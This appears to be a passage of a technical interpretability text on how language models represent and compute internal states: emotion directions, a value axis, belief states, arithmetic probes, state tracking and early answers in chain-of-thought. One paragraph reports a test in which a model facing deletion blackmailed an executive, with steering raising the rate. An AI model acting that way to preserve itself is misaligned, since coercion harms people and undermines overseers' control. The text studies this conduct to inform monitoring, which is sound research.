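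The emotion persisted a little. However, the state of a marriage is still relevant to an anniversary party, so the model could have recalled the emotion when it was needed. A description of kitchen tiles would be a stricter test because it is unrelated to the marriage.

The clearest sign of recall came from 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both again. At a word such as "her", the reading for the emotion of the person it refers to was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. This pattern would be expected if the model uses the pronoun to identify the person and then retrieves that person's emotion through attention. The readings fit this account but don't prove it, because they don't show which earlier positions the information came from. Replacing the keys and values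 at those positions would test it directly. The second mention also came only a sentence after the first, so the experiment provides little evidence about recall over hundreds of tokens.

A reading can also be flat because the investigator chose the wrong direction. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the two speakers had randomly assigned emotions, and fitted one set of vectors for the emotion of the person speaking and another for that of the other person. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, so an investigator who used only the first might conclude that the model had stopped representing the user's fear when the assistant began to speak, even though the second set could still detect it. The "other speaker" vectors aren't specific to the user or the assistant, and vectors fitted on dialogues between two generic characters were very similar.

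A local state can still have large effects. The researchers placed an earlier version of the model in a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be wiped and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, scaled to 5% of the residual stream's typical length, raised this rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to zero. A monitor for desperation therefore has to read the positions where the model weighs its options, because a reading taken during a routine email could miss the state.

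### The search for an emotion that stays on

Sofroniew and colleagues fitted the story vectors on text that expresses emotion, so the vectors could have missed an emotion that the model maintains silently, which might have its own direction. To look for such a direction, they trained a new probe on dialogues in which a preamble describes how a character feels and the character's own words may or may not show it. The probe was a logistic regression that chose among 15 emotions, so chance accuracy was 6.7%. They tested it on a held-out tenth of the data.

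| Relation between the character's emotion and words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The words express the emotion | 71.3% |
| The character hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| The conversation is about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The character writes a story about people with another emotion | 76.0% |
| The character discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers discounted these figures as evidence of a persistent state, although the probe did well even when the character never expressed the emotion. When they ran the probe on a large set of natural documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned idiosyncratic patterns in the training dialogues.

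The way the dialogues were made supports this suspicion. In four of the five conditions, a language model wrote the character's words after being told what the character really felt, and it may have left traces of that emotion despite instructions to hide it. The fifth, the neutral-topic condition, used ready-made dialogues and the model wrote only the preamble, so the character's words couldn't reflect the emotion. Accuracy there was about half that in the other conditions.

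But 38.6% is still almost six times the chance rate, so some information from the preamble must have reached the later tokens. It could be a lingering trace of the word "desperate", like the irrelevant digits that Shalev Merin could read at the end of a prompt. Being able to read such a trace doesn't show that any later computation uses it.

The check on natural text isn't decisive either. Even if a direction does represent hidden emotion, the passages where its reading is highest could look puzzling, because the text may not show what a character is hiding. The low readings across all the documents are harder to reconcile with such a direction, because natural text contains many characters whose feelings matter for what comes next.

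Sofroniew and colleagues leave open two ways a model could hold a persistent emotional state. The model might encode the state nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe would miss it at every position, but a more flexible probe that passes the usual controls should be able to read it on neutral text. Or the state might be implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which attention can recall it. Even the best probe could then fail on neutral text, while replacing those keys and values would change how the character behaves later. The emotion would be stored, and it would be persistent only in the sense that the model could always recall it.

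In a related attempt to find a hidden state, researchers took 15 emotions and generated dialogues in which a character feels one and displays another. They then averaged the model's activations over all dialogues with the same hidden emotion. The resulting "anger" vector was most active where someone says "I am not angry" in circumstances that would make most people angry. When the researchers added such vectors while the model wrote the lines of an openly upset character, the character typically denied the feeling. Adding the vectors also had little or no effect on the rate of blackmail. So they seem to represent the act of deflecting an emotion rather than an emotion that the model maintains without expressing it.

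### The value axis in Qwen3-8B

Emotions come and go in a text, but whether the current approach is working matters throughout a long task, so it is a better candidate for a persistent state. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the "value" of a situation is the reward the system can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a similar quantity in Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

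They used 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 played the part of the player, which let the researchers decide when the player discovers the rule. They took the first paragraph written after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the rule. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the player has not yet met the condition before the dash and has met it afterwards. The axis is the difference between the average activations on the two sides, averaged over conversations $c$:

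$$v = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{c} \big(\bar h^{\,c}_{\text{after}} - \bar h^{\,c}_{\text{before}}\big).$$

A reading is the cosine similarity between this axis and the residual stream, averaged over the tokens of interest. On 25 rules not used to build it, the axis at layers 21 and 22 separated the tokens before the decisive one from those after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

This score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph. A direction that tracks position in the paragraph could also score well, and such directions are common in language models. Results on other tasks are more informative. Jiang and colleagues had the model attempt 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The reading was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, it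 was higher on "no", so the axis doesn't simply detect agreement. The reading over the last ten tokens before the reply also predicted whether the model would usually say its answer was correct, with an AUROC above 0.75.

The axis also tracked when the model changed course within a solution. Of 4,550 attempts, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". These attempts had lower readings on average, and the reading dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. The drop alone could simply reflect that the model was about to write "Wait". The lower average over stretches of 500 tokens suggests a longer-lasting state, though the moments around the backtracking may contribute to that lower average.

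On programming problems, the reading was higher for correct solutions than for corrupted ones. But one corruption only replaced the variable names with single letters, which makes a program harder to read but not wrong, and it lowered the reading more reliably than real bugs did. The axis may therefore measure how well the work appears to be going, which is a less useful guide to whether it will succeed.

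To test whether the model uses the axis, Jiang and colleagues added it to the activations at layer 21. Pushing towards high value made the model more likely to predict that an unfinished solution would succeed, and less likely to backtrack. The model also wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects, including long, rambling comments. The quantity therefore affects the model's behaviour as well as being readable from its activations, at least while it is writing an answer.

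### At every token or only in the assistant's output

The evidence that value is always active comes almost entirely from text in the assistant's turn. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "accordion", whenever it appeared in a list of options. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In ten of these copies, they checked how often the preferred word had the highest reading of all the options.

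| Where the word stands | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's reply | 24.1% | 35.9% |
| User's message | 19.3% | 20.2% |

The training changed the reading on the value axis only in the reply. According to a footnote in the paper, raising an option's value on this axis within the user's message also didn't make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues call the axis "inert" in the user's message, where the assistant hasn't yet committed to a direction. A different axis, which contrasts paragraphs from before and after the first positive feedback, did respond to the preferred word in both the user's message and the reply. Adding it to the option in the user's message raised the rate at which the model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. That axis may represent how good something is, while the value axis represents the assistant's confidence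 in what it is doing.

"Inert" is too strong a word for what the experiment shows. The comparison tested only whether a preferred word stands out in a short list, so a general signal of how the task is going could still be present at every token of the list. The axis is informative before the reply begins. The researchers measured it at the last token before the reply on 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A third of the prompts in the top quarter of readings asked the model to extract information from a supplied text, compared with none in the bottom quarter.

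The persistence test would distinguish a value that stays active from one recalled when needed. Suppose an assistant has spent 2,000 tokens on a task, succeeding in one version and failing in the other, and the user then pastes the same long log file into both. If $D_t$ stays above zero throughout the log, the value is active during the user's text too. If it drops to zero and returns when the assistant resumes, the model recalls the value or works it out again. Jiang and colleagues mention 2026 work by Kumaran and colleagues that favours recall for a related quantity, in which the model stored its confidence in an answer at positions next to the answer and retrieved it when asked. For now, the results support the claim that one fairly small model tracks the value through its own output.

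### Belief states in small transformers

For some artificial data, theory predicts exactly what a neural network should track at every token. Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024) used data from hidden Markov models in the online post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A hidden Markov model has a few hidden states. At each step, fixed probabilities determine which token it emits and which state it moves to. An observer sees only the tokens.

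One of their examples has three states. State A always emits 0 and moves to B. State B always emits 1 and moves to C. State C emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A. Someone who knows these rules but starts watching at an arbitrary moment should give each state a probability of one third, and then update these probabilities after each token by Bayes' rule. If $b_i$ is the current probability of state $i$, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to $j$, the new probability of state $j$ is

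$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ik}} .$$

| Tokens seen | A | B | C | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row of probabilities is a belief state, which summarises everything in the past that helps predict the future. The next token is equally uncertain after "1, 0" and after "1, 0, 1", but the two belief states give different predictions for the token after that. It is 1 three times out of four after "1, 0", but certain to be 0 after "1, 0, 1", because C always leads to A.

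Why would a model trained only to predict the next token keep these cases apart? Training scores it at every position, and the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

$$P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k} \mid x_{\le t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_{t+i} \mid x_{<t+i}) .$$

A model that predicts every next token correctly has in effect learned the whole distribution over futures. If it treated "1, 0" and "1, 0, 1" as equivalent, it would make worse predictions one step later. Keeping the belief state up to date is a compact way to avoid such errors.

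This argument doesn't prove that the belief state must be readable at each position, because a transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens and could compute what it needs from them each time. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), the paper that followed the post, also mentions a network with hand-picked weights that solves one such prediction task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Whether trained networks represent them linearly has to be tested by experiment.

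Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each hidden state. The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token, then used linear regression to map the final layer's activations to the correct belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, though its detail was missing early in training. When the researchers shuffled which inputs belonged to which belief states, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary labels.

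The Mess3 result is less surprising than the theory behind it, because each of its hidden states favours a different token. A model that computes the next-token probabilities therefore already has enough information to determine the belief state. Processes in which different belief states give the same next-token prediction are a stronger test. In experiments on such processes, the belief states were spread over earlier layers and poorly represented in the last one. The final layer only has to predict the next token, so it can drop distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Testing for persistence only at the final layer would miss those distinctions.

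A belief state counts as persistent under the test because it can be read at every token. But the transformer has to assemble it at each position, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes attention as doing this by moving information within the space of belief states. The same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which pass a state from one token to the next. Being able to read a state at every token therefore doesn't show whether the network carries it forward or reconstructs it.

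Anna's anger also affects the future of her story, so the theory might seem to predict that it is readable in the kitchen too. The difference may be how often the information is useful. In Mess3, the hidden state affects every token, whereas her anger may not matter for hundreds of tokens, and a model with thousands of such facts to track can leave them in its keys and values. This explanation is plausible but untested. Shai and colleagues studied only simple processes with tiny vocabularies, and they didn't test whether the network moves between belief states by the predicted rule.

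### Selecting a belief when the question comes

Some states seem to form only when a question requires them. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup itself. It could store "blue" with a label marking it as Anna's belief, or it could store both colours in the same format and choose between them when the question arrives.

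The researchers searched the residual stream for subspaces of a few directions that control the answer when copied from one run into another. They found two kinds, which they call the value slot and the router. The value slot holds the colour. The router lies at the position of the question and determines whether the model answers with the belief or the fact. They then tested whether a subspace trained on questions about belief also works on questions about reality, and vice versa.

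| Effect on the other type of question | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Router | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A score of 1 means copying the subspace fully shifts the answer. The value slot works almost equally well for both types of question, so it appears to hold "blue" without recording whose blue it is. The router for belief questions has little or no effect on reality questions. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model separates belief from reality at the question by selecting which value to read.

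Although the value slot holds no label, there could still be one elsewhere. The router has to select the right clause, so something at or near the two colours must differ, perhaps in the keys that attention uses to match them. The pointers and addresses of the lookback mechanism would provide such a difference.

The model can also answer when the text doesn't state Anna's belief but says that she saw Ben paint the cup blue, so the model has to infer what she thinks. Changing who saw the painting reversed these inferred beliefs in about 99% of cases but had almost no effect on beliefs stated in the text. Still, a subspace trained to control one type of belief also largely controlled the other, with scores from 0.74 to 1.00. The evidence that the inferred route depends on what Anna saw comes from changing the text, and the route was not traced to particular attention heads.

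In the persistence test, a probe might therefore fail to detect "Anna believes the cup is blue" between the opening and the question even if the model still had the information. The cache could hold both the colour and whatever identifies its clause before anything in the residual stream combines them. A probe for the combination would then succeed only after the question made the model select Anna's belief. The study shows where this selection happens in short prompts, but a model reading a long story might prepare the answer earlier.

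## Finding when an intermediate result is computed

Given the problem "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?", a language model could add 2 and 3 as soon as it has read them. It could also wait until it has to write the value of B, or reach the answer without ever representing B separately. A researcher can try to distinguish these cases by finding where the 5 can first be decoded from the model's activations.

### A grid of probes

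The investigator trains a separate probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. All the problems follow one template, so a given position always holds the same part of the same equation. The date of a variable $v$ is the first position $t$ at which a probe on any layer $\ell$ passes a chosen accuracy, here 90%:

$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t : \max_\ell\, \mathrm{acc}(t,\ell,v) > 0.9\,\}.$$

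Positions are counted from the start of the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), so a negative date means the value was readable before the model wrote anything.

The date is too late if the model already holds the value in a form that a linear probe can't read, and too early if the probe computes the value itself. Even a linear probe can do this when the value is a sum. Suppose the activations hold the sizes of two digits $a$ and $b$ along two directions. A combination of those directions gives $x = a + b$, and a ten-way probe can give each digit $k$ the score $kx - k^2/2$, which is highest at $k = x$. The probe would then read the sum perfectly even if the model had only copied the digits.

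### Arithmetic before and during the written reasoning

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, applied such a grid to nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The models solved short chains of equations after seeing three worked examples, and got nearly all of them right. Each probe was trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000. The table gives the best probe accuracy across all positions and layers for Qwen2.5-7B.

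| Problem | Value probed | Steps needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5 | C (not needed for A) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Only the value stated directly in the problem passed 90% before the reasoning began. Every value that had to be calculated and was needed for the answer passed 90% during the reasoning. In "A=1+B, B=2+3", B became readable just before the model wrote "B=5", and A just before it wrote "A=6". At those moments the value is also the next token, so the model must have computed it by then.

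The partial scores are harder to interpret. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% for the two-step value A before the reasoning, which is probably what a probe gets by always predicting the most common digit. Scores near 50% for one-step values therefore reflect some real information, and a 50% threshold would have dated the computation of a few of those values much earlier. That information may come from the addition trick above. The problems mix plus and minus signs, so a probe that added the digits regardless of the sign would be right about half the time if the signs were equally common. The match with 50% may be a coincidence, since the corresponding score was 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B and 29.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. But this explanation would fit Shalev Merin's finding that Qwen2.5-7B mixes the numbers at the end of a prompt in much the same way whichever operation the problem calls for.

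In a preprint of the same study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) had concluded instead that models solve one-step subproblems while reading the question, including ones that the answer doesn't need. They reported that probes on Qwen2.5-7B could read B in "A=1+B, B=2+3" with 99.7% accuracy before the reasoning began, compared with 50.5% in the published version.

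The score probably fell because the published version doesn't allow the same arithmetic expression to appear in both the training and the test problems. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two one-digit numbers have a one-digit result, so each appears about 90 times in 10,000 training problems. A probe can therefore learn to associate the activation pattern for "2+3" with the label 5, even if the model hasn't computed 5. Probes trained under the stricter split still reach 100% during the reasoning, so the split isn't unreasonably hard. If the model had represented 5 in the same way for "1+4" and "2+3" before the reasoning, a probe trained on one should have worked on the other at that stage too.

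### Patching one equation at a time

To check when each value was computed, Kudo and colleagues patched activations between pairs of problems in Qwen2.5-7B, replacing those for one equation in four layers at a time. They counted how often the next value the model wrote changed to the one from the other problem. Patching the problem statement had little effect on the final answer, while patching the written reasoning often changed it. The "5" in "B=5" depended on the copy of "B=2+3" that the model had just written, and hardly at all on the original in the question. In general, a patch changed the next value only when applied to the equation being written or to the latest equation that stated something needed for that value.

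This supports the late dates, but the researchers held the written text fixed while they patched, so even a model that had worked out B early could have recalculated it from the "2+3" already in its context. In one of the preprint's experiments, replacing the activations at two positions in the question's "B=2+3" changed the final answer in every test when the model went on to write its own reasoning, and in none when it had to keep the original text. The question therefore affects the answer through what the model writes. The patched positions also carry information about the digits, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that they also encoded the sum.

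Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is faithful to how the models reach the answer. Their evidence supports this well for problems of this kind, where each step is a short calculation and the model writes out every step.

### Tracking a shuffled row of objects

Writing a result down lets a model use it as input to the next forward pass. Without that help, a model that has to follow a changing situation might be expected to update a running state after every token. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested this on models that they trained to follow a row of three or five objects through a series of reorderings. If $a_0, a_1, \dots$ are the reorderings, the state after step $t$ is the product

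$$s_t = a_0 a_1 \cdots a_t,$$

meaning that the reorderings apply from left to right. The model has to give the state at every step, but it never receives its own earlier answers as input.

A model could in principle update the state one step at a time, but each step would need another layer. Within one pass, layer 5 at a given position can read only what earlier positions held at layer 4 or below. The model must therefore finish computing $s_4$ a layer before $s_5$, and $s_3$ a layer before $s_4$. A 12-layer model, such as the Pythia-160M that Li and colleagues used for most of the work, would run out of layers after about 12 steps, while their sequences had 100 steps.

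An associative scan is much faster. It relies on the fact that $(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$ equals $a_0a_1a_2a_3$, so a model can combine neighbouring reorderings before it knows the state they apply to. Each layer doubles the length of the stretch that a position covers. For eight reorderings it goes like this:

| Layer | Held at the last position | Prefix that must be patched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_7$ | 1 token |
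| 1 | $a_6a_7$ | 2 tokens |
| 2 | $a_4a_5a_6a_7$ | 4 tokens |
| 3 | $a_0a_1\cdots a_7 = s_7$ | 8 tokens |

Seven layers are enough for 100 reorderings. Until layer 3, the last position in this example holds a rule for turning one state into another, so a probe for the current state should find nothing there.

The table's right-hand column comes from prefix patching, which dates the movement of information. The investigator takes a sequence and a corrupted copy that differs only in its first reordering. While the model processes the corrupted copy, the investigator replaces the activations of the first few positions at one layer with those from the original, and sees whether the original answer returns. A common score for this is

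$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}(\text{patched}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted})}{\mathrm{LD}(\text{original}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted})},$$

where LD is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the corrupted one. A score of 1 means full recovery. At layer 0, only the first position knows about $a_0$, so patching that position is enough. By layer 2 in the table, the information that will reach the answer sits at the fourth position, and a patch that stops at the third comes too late. The required prefix therefore doubles with each layer under a scan. It would grow by one token per layer under step-by-step updating, and jump to the whole sequence after a fixed number of layers if the model combined everything at once.

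In some of the trained models, the prefix grew as a scan predicts, and the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth. Other models first used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps. Parities add up along the sequence regardless of the order of the steps, so a few early layers can compute the total by counting the odd steps. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible states (60 of the 120 for five objects), and a scan then works out which of the rest is correct.

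The shortcut appears in both probing and patching. A parity probe reaches full accuracy in the early layers, long before the state probe does. Patching produces an intermediate region where a prefix of moderate length restores everything about the original answer except its parity. Models that use the shortcut have some early attention heads that attend mainly to the odd reorderings, which models that only scan lack.

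In several of the scan-only models, linear probes could recover the full state in later layers but could not recover parity at any layer, even though the state determines parity. Probing only for parity would have made these models look as if they never tracked the objects.

In both kinds of model, the last layer holds a correct state at every token, as in some of the belief-state experiments. But the models compute each state from the reorderings, sharing some intermediate products between states, rather than by updating the previous state.

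Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating or of fully parallel computation, but they note that a model can match an algorithm's signatures without using that algorithm, even though any model that uses it must match them. The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models usually learned the scan if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity shortcut if they started from random weights, while GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. These are small models trained for this one task, so the results show what a transformer can learn to do but are weaker evidence of how a large chatbot follows a chess game.

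### Final answers readable early in the reasoning

The arithmetic results suggest that a model's final answer exists only near the end of its reasoning, but for questions that mostly need recall, the answer is often there from the beginning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which write long reasoning before they answer. It tested them on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers general and academic knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems that often take several steps.

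At many points in each piece of reasoning, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways.

- A probe used the activations up to that point.
- "Forced answering" cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option.
- A second language model read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the first steps, while the text reader was not accurate until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this difference as the gap between the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement, which is 0 when both improve at the same rate.

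| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and moderate for GPT-OSS. The text reader's task is also harder than the probe's, because it may name an answer only when the model has committed to one in the text, whereas the probe always outputs a guess. This difference explains part of the gap on easy questions. Forced answering avoids this problem and also shows that the models could often have answered immediately.

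Whether the answer is readable depends on the type of probe. Ordinary linear probes, which use one token's activations, performed near chance at all layers and positions, so a monitor that sampled single tokens would have missed the answer. The successful probe pools the activations of every token so far, using learned weights to favour the informative ones. We would expect this if the answer were stored at some tokens and absent from the residual stream at most others.

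An answer that a probe can read early could be a settled conclusion or a first guess. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that, so the first guess did not change. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it had to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. In other responses, the first guess changed. On a question about Python 3, the probe assigned 90% confidence to the answer for Python 2 until the model identified the difference between versions at step 38. Both the text and the probe's reading then moved to another option.

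Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. This is good evidence that much of the reasoning on those questions was unnecessary for the answer, but it doesn't show that a particular sentence had no effect in a particular response.

When a result is computed also depends on the model. With a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on the same easy questions and became accurate only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model can need several steps to solve a problem that a large model answers from recall.

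Within a single response, the probe's timing was less reliable. Boppana and colleagues checked whether sudden changes in the probe's reading came just before or just after the model backtracked or expressed a realisation in its text. The order differed between models and datasets, and changed with the size of the time window. Backtracking and realisations were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was less confident, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty somewhere in the response, even if the probe doesn't show exactly when it was resolved.

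### Work done now for later tokens

A model might compute a result well before using it for either of two reasons. Suppose Anna's anger is readable at token 10 and the model uses it at token 250. The model might compute it at token 10 because training has favored computing information there that later positions will need, even if this makes its prediction of token 11 worse. Or the anger might help predict token 11 and also happen to be useful later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first explanation pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs.

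Probes can't separate them, because both predict a readable value at token 10. Wu and colleagues changed the training instead. Imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights, and let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$. The total training signal is then

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$ itself. Those with $j > i$ adjust the computation at $i$ to improve later predictions, and only they train the model to pre-cache. "Myopic" training removes the $j > i$ terms. A myopic model can still use information from earlier tokens, but its earlier positions were not trained to compute anything useful for later ones. The myopia gap is how much worse this model predicts than an ordinary one, and it measures how much pre-caching helped the ordinary model.

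They first built a task that requires it. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$. It usually has to repeat that number, but with probability $p$ it must instead output

$$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10}).$$

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer. One layer of a small transformer can't compute ten sines at once, but the transformer can easily compute one sine at each position and add them later.

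| Error when the sum is needed with probability $p$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. In the ordinary models, probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of the previous ten numbers after the second. The model learned to compute each sine even when $p$ is 0.01, which leaves a 90% chance that no later position will use it ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). A value can therefore be active at every step even though the model rarely uses it.

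The results were different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 from scratch on 64-token passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A model that couldn't see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use, and worse later on. In another comparison, a model received its past activations from the ordinary GPT-2 and was trained only to make the current prediction. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the ordinary model sacrifices very little accuracy on the current prediction to help with later ones.

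Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what a small language model has available from earlier positions. Pre-caching became more important with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. That trend is less certain than the GPT-2 result, because the Pythia models had already been trained in the ordinary way and were trained further for only a short period. The 64-token passages were also too short to test for preparation over hundreds of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it happens when a model reads a long story or writes a long solution.

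### Measuring shared information without a probe

Comparing models trained in two ways gives an average over all text, so it doesn't show how far ahead the activations encode information for a given kind of task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure this but had difficulty using probes. They trained two-layer probes on the activations of a whole prefix from a model of an artificial grammar. The probes clearly beat chance at predicting the next token but not later ones. When the probes instead predicted the model's own final-layer activations at later positions, their errors were about the same at every distance.

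A probe's error is a poor measure of shared information because it depends on how hard the target is to predict. For example, if $X$ is one of ten equally likely non-zero numbers, a target that is always 0 shares no information with $X$, but a probe predicts it perfectly. A target that equals $X$ half the time and is 0 otherwise shares about 1.66 bits with $X$, but a probe will make many mistakes predicting it.

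Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead compressed the activations of the whole prefix into one of 256 codes, and the final-layer activations at a later position into one of 64. The compressing networks learned only to reconstruct the activations, so nobody told them what to look for. Counting how often each pair of codes occurs together gives the mutual information,

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\, \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

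which is zero when knowing one code gives no help in guessing the other.

In the artificial grammar, the prefix shared only about a fifth as much information with the model's state ten tokens later as with the state that produces the next token. The other task was to find a route through a small network of numbered nodes, always from node 1 to node 2, given a shuffled list of the network's connections. In this task the information lasted, and on short routes the prefix shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal.

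Activations could contain information about a later node without planning, because the list of connections already includes the whole route and they could be copying it. A further comparison tested this with networks that each had two correct routes and a decoy of the same length that never reached the goal. When the model took one correct route, the activations before its answer shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, which the model solved 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. All three routes appear in the list, so copying alone should give a ratio of about 1.

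The model must have done some work on the problem before answering, though perhaps not much. Node 2 is always the goal, so any node listed next to a 2 is a good candidate for the last stop before it on a correct route. Marking those nodes would raise the ratio and explain the extra information about the second intermediate node. Marking them is the first step of working backwards, but the model could do it without having found a complete route.

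The compression limits what the method can detect. For short routes, it reduces an average of 591,360 numbers to a single code that can carry at most 8 bits, so a low value may mean that the code left out the relevant information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within the same set-up.

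## Testing whether a readable quantity is used

A grid of probes shows where and when a quantity is readable. To find out whether the model uses it, an investigator has to change the activations during a forward pass and see what happens to the output.

### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property.

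- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property on some input.

A good probe satisfies the first criterion. For the second, Harding proposes an intervention $a$ that makes the property harder to read and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the system was using the information, its performance should get worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property, so Harding lets probes stand in for them. The intervention has to make every plausible and successful probe $g$ less certain:

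$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big) \quad \text{for every } g \in G,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probe's prediction and $G$ is the set of such probes. Both parts of the requirement are hard to meet. A removal can miss a copy of the information that the later layers still read, and it can damage other properties that share the same vector.

The third criterion matters for explaining mistakes. In Harding's example, a model rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it encoded "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to encode a noun should make the model accept the sentence. The same reasoning can show whether a direction thought to represent Anna's anger actually represents shouting. Suppose the reading is high when she is shouting for joy. If the model wrongly represents her as angry, its later answers should describe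 her as angry, and lowering the reading should correct them.

### Removing a direction

The simplest test of use subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\, v .$$

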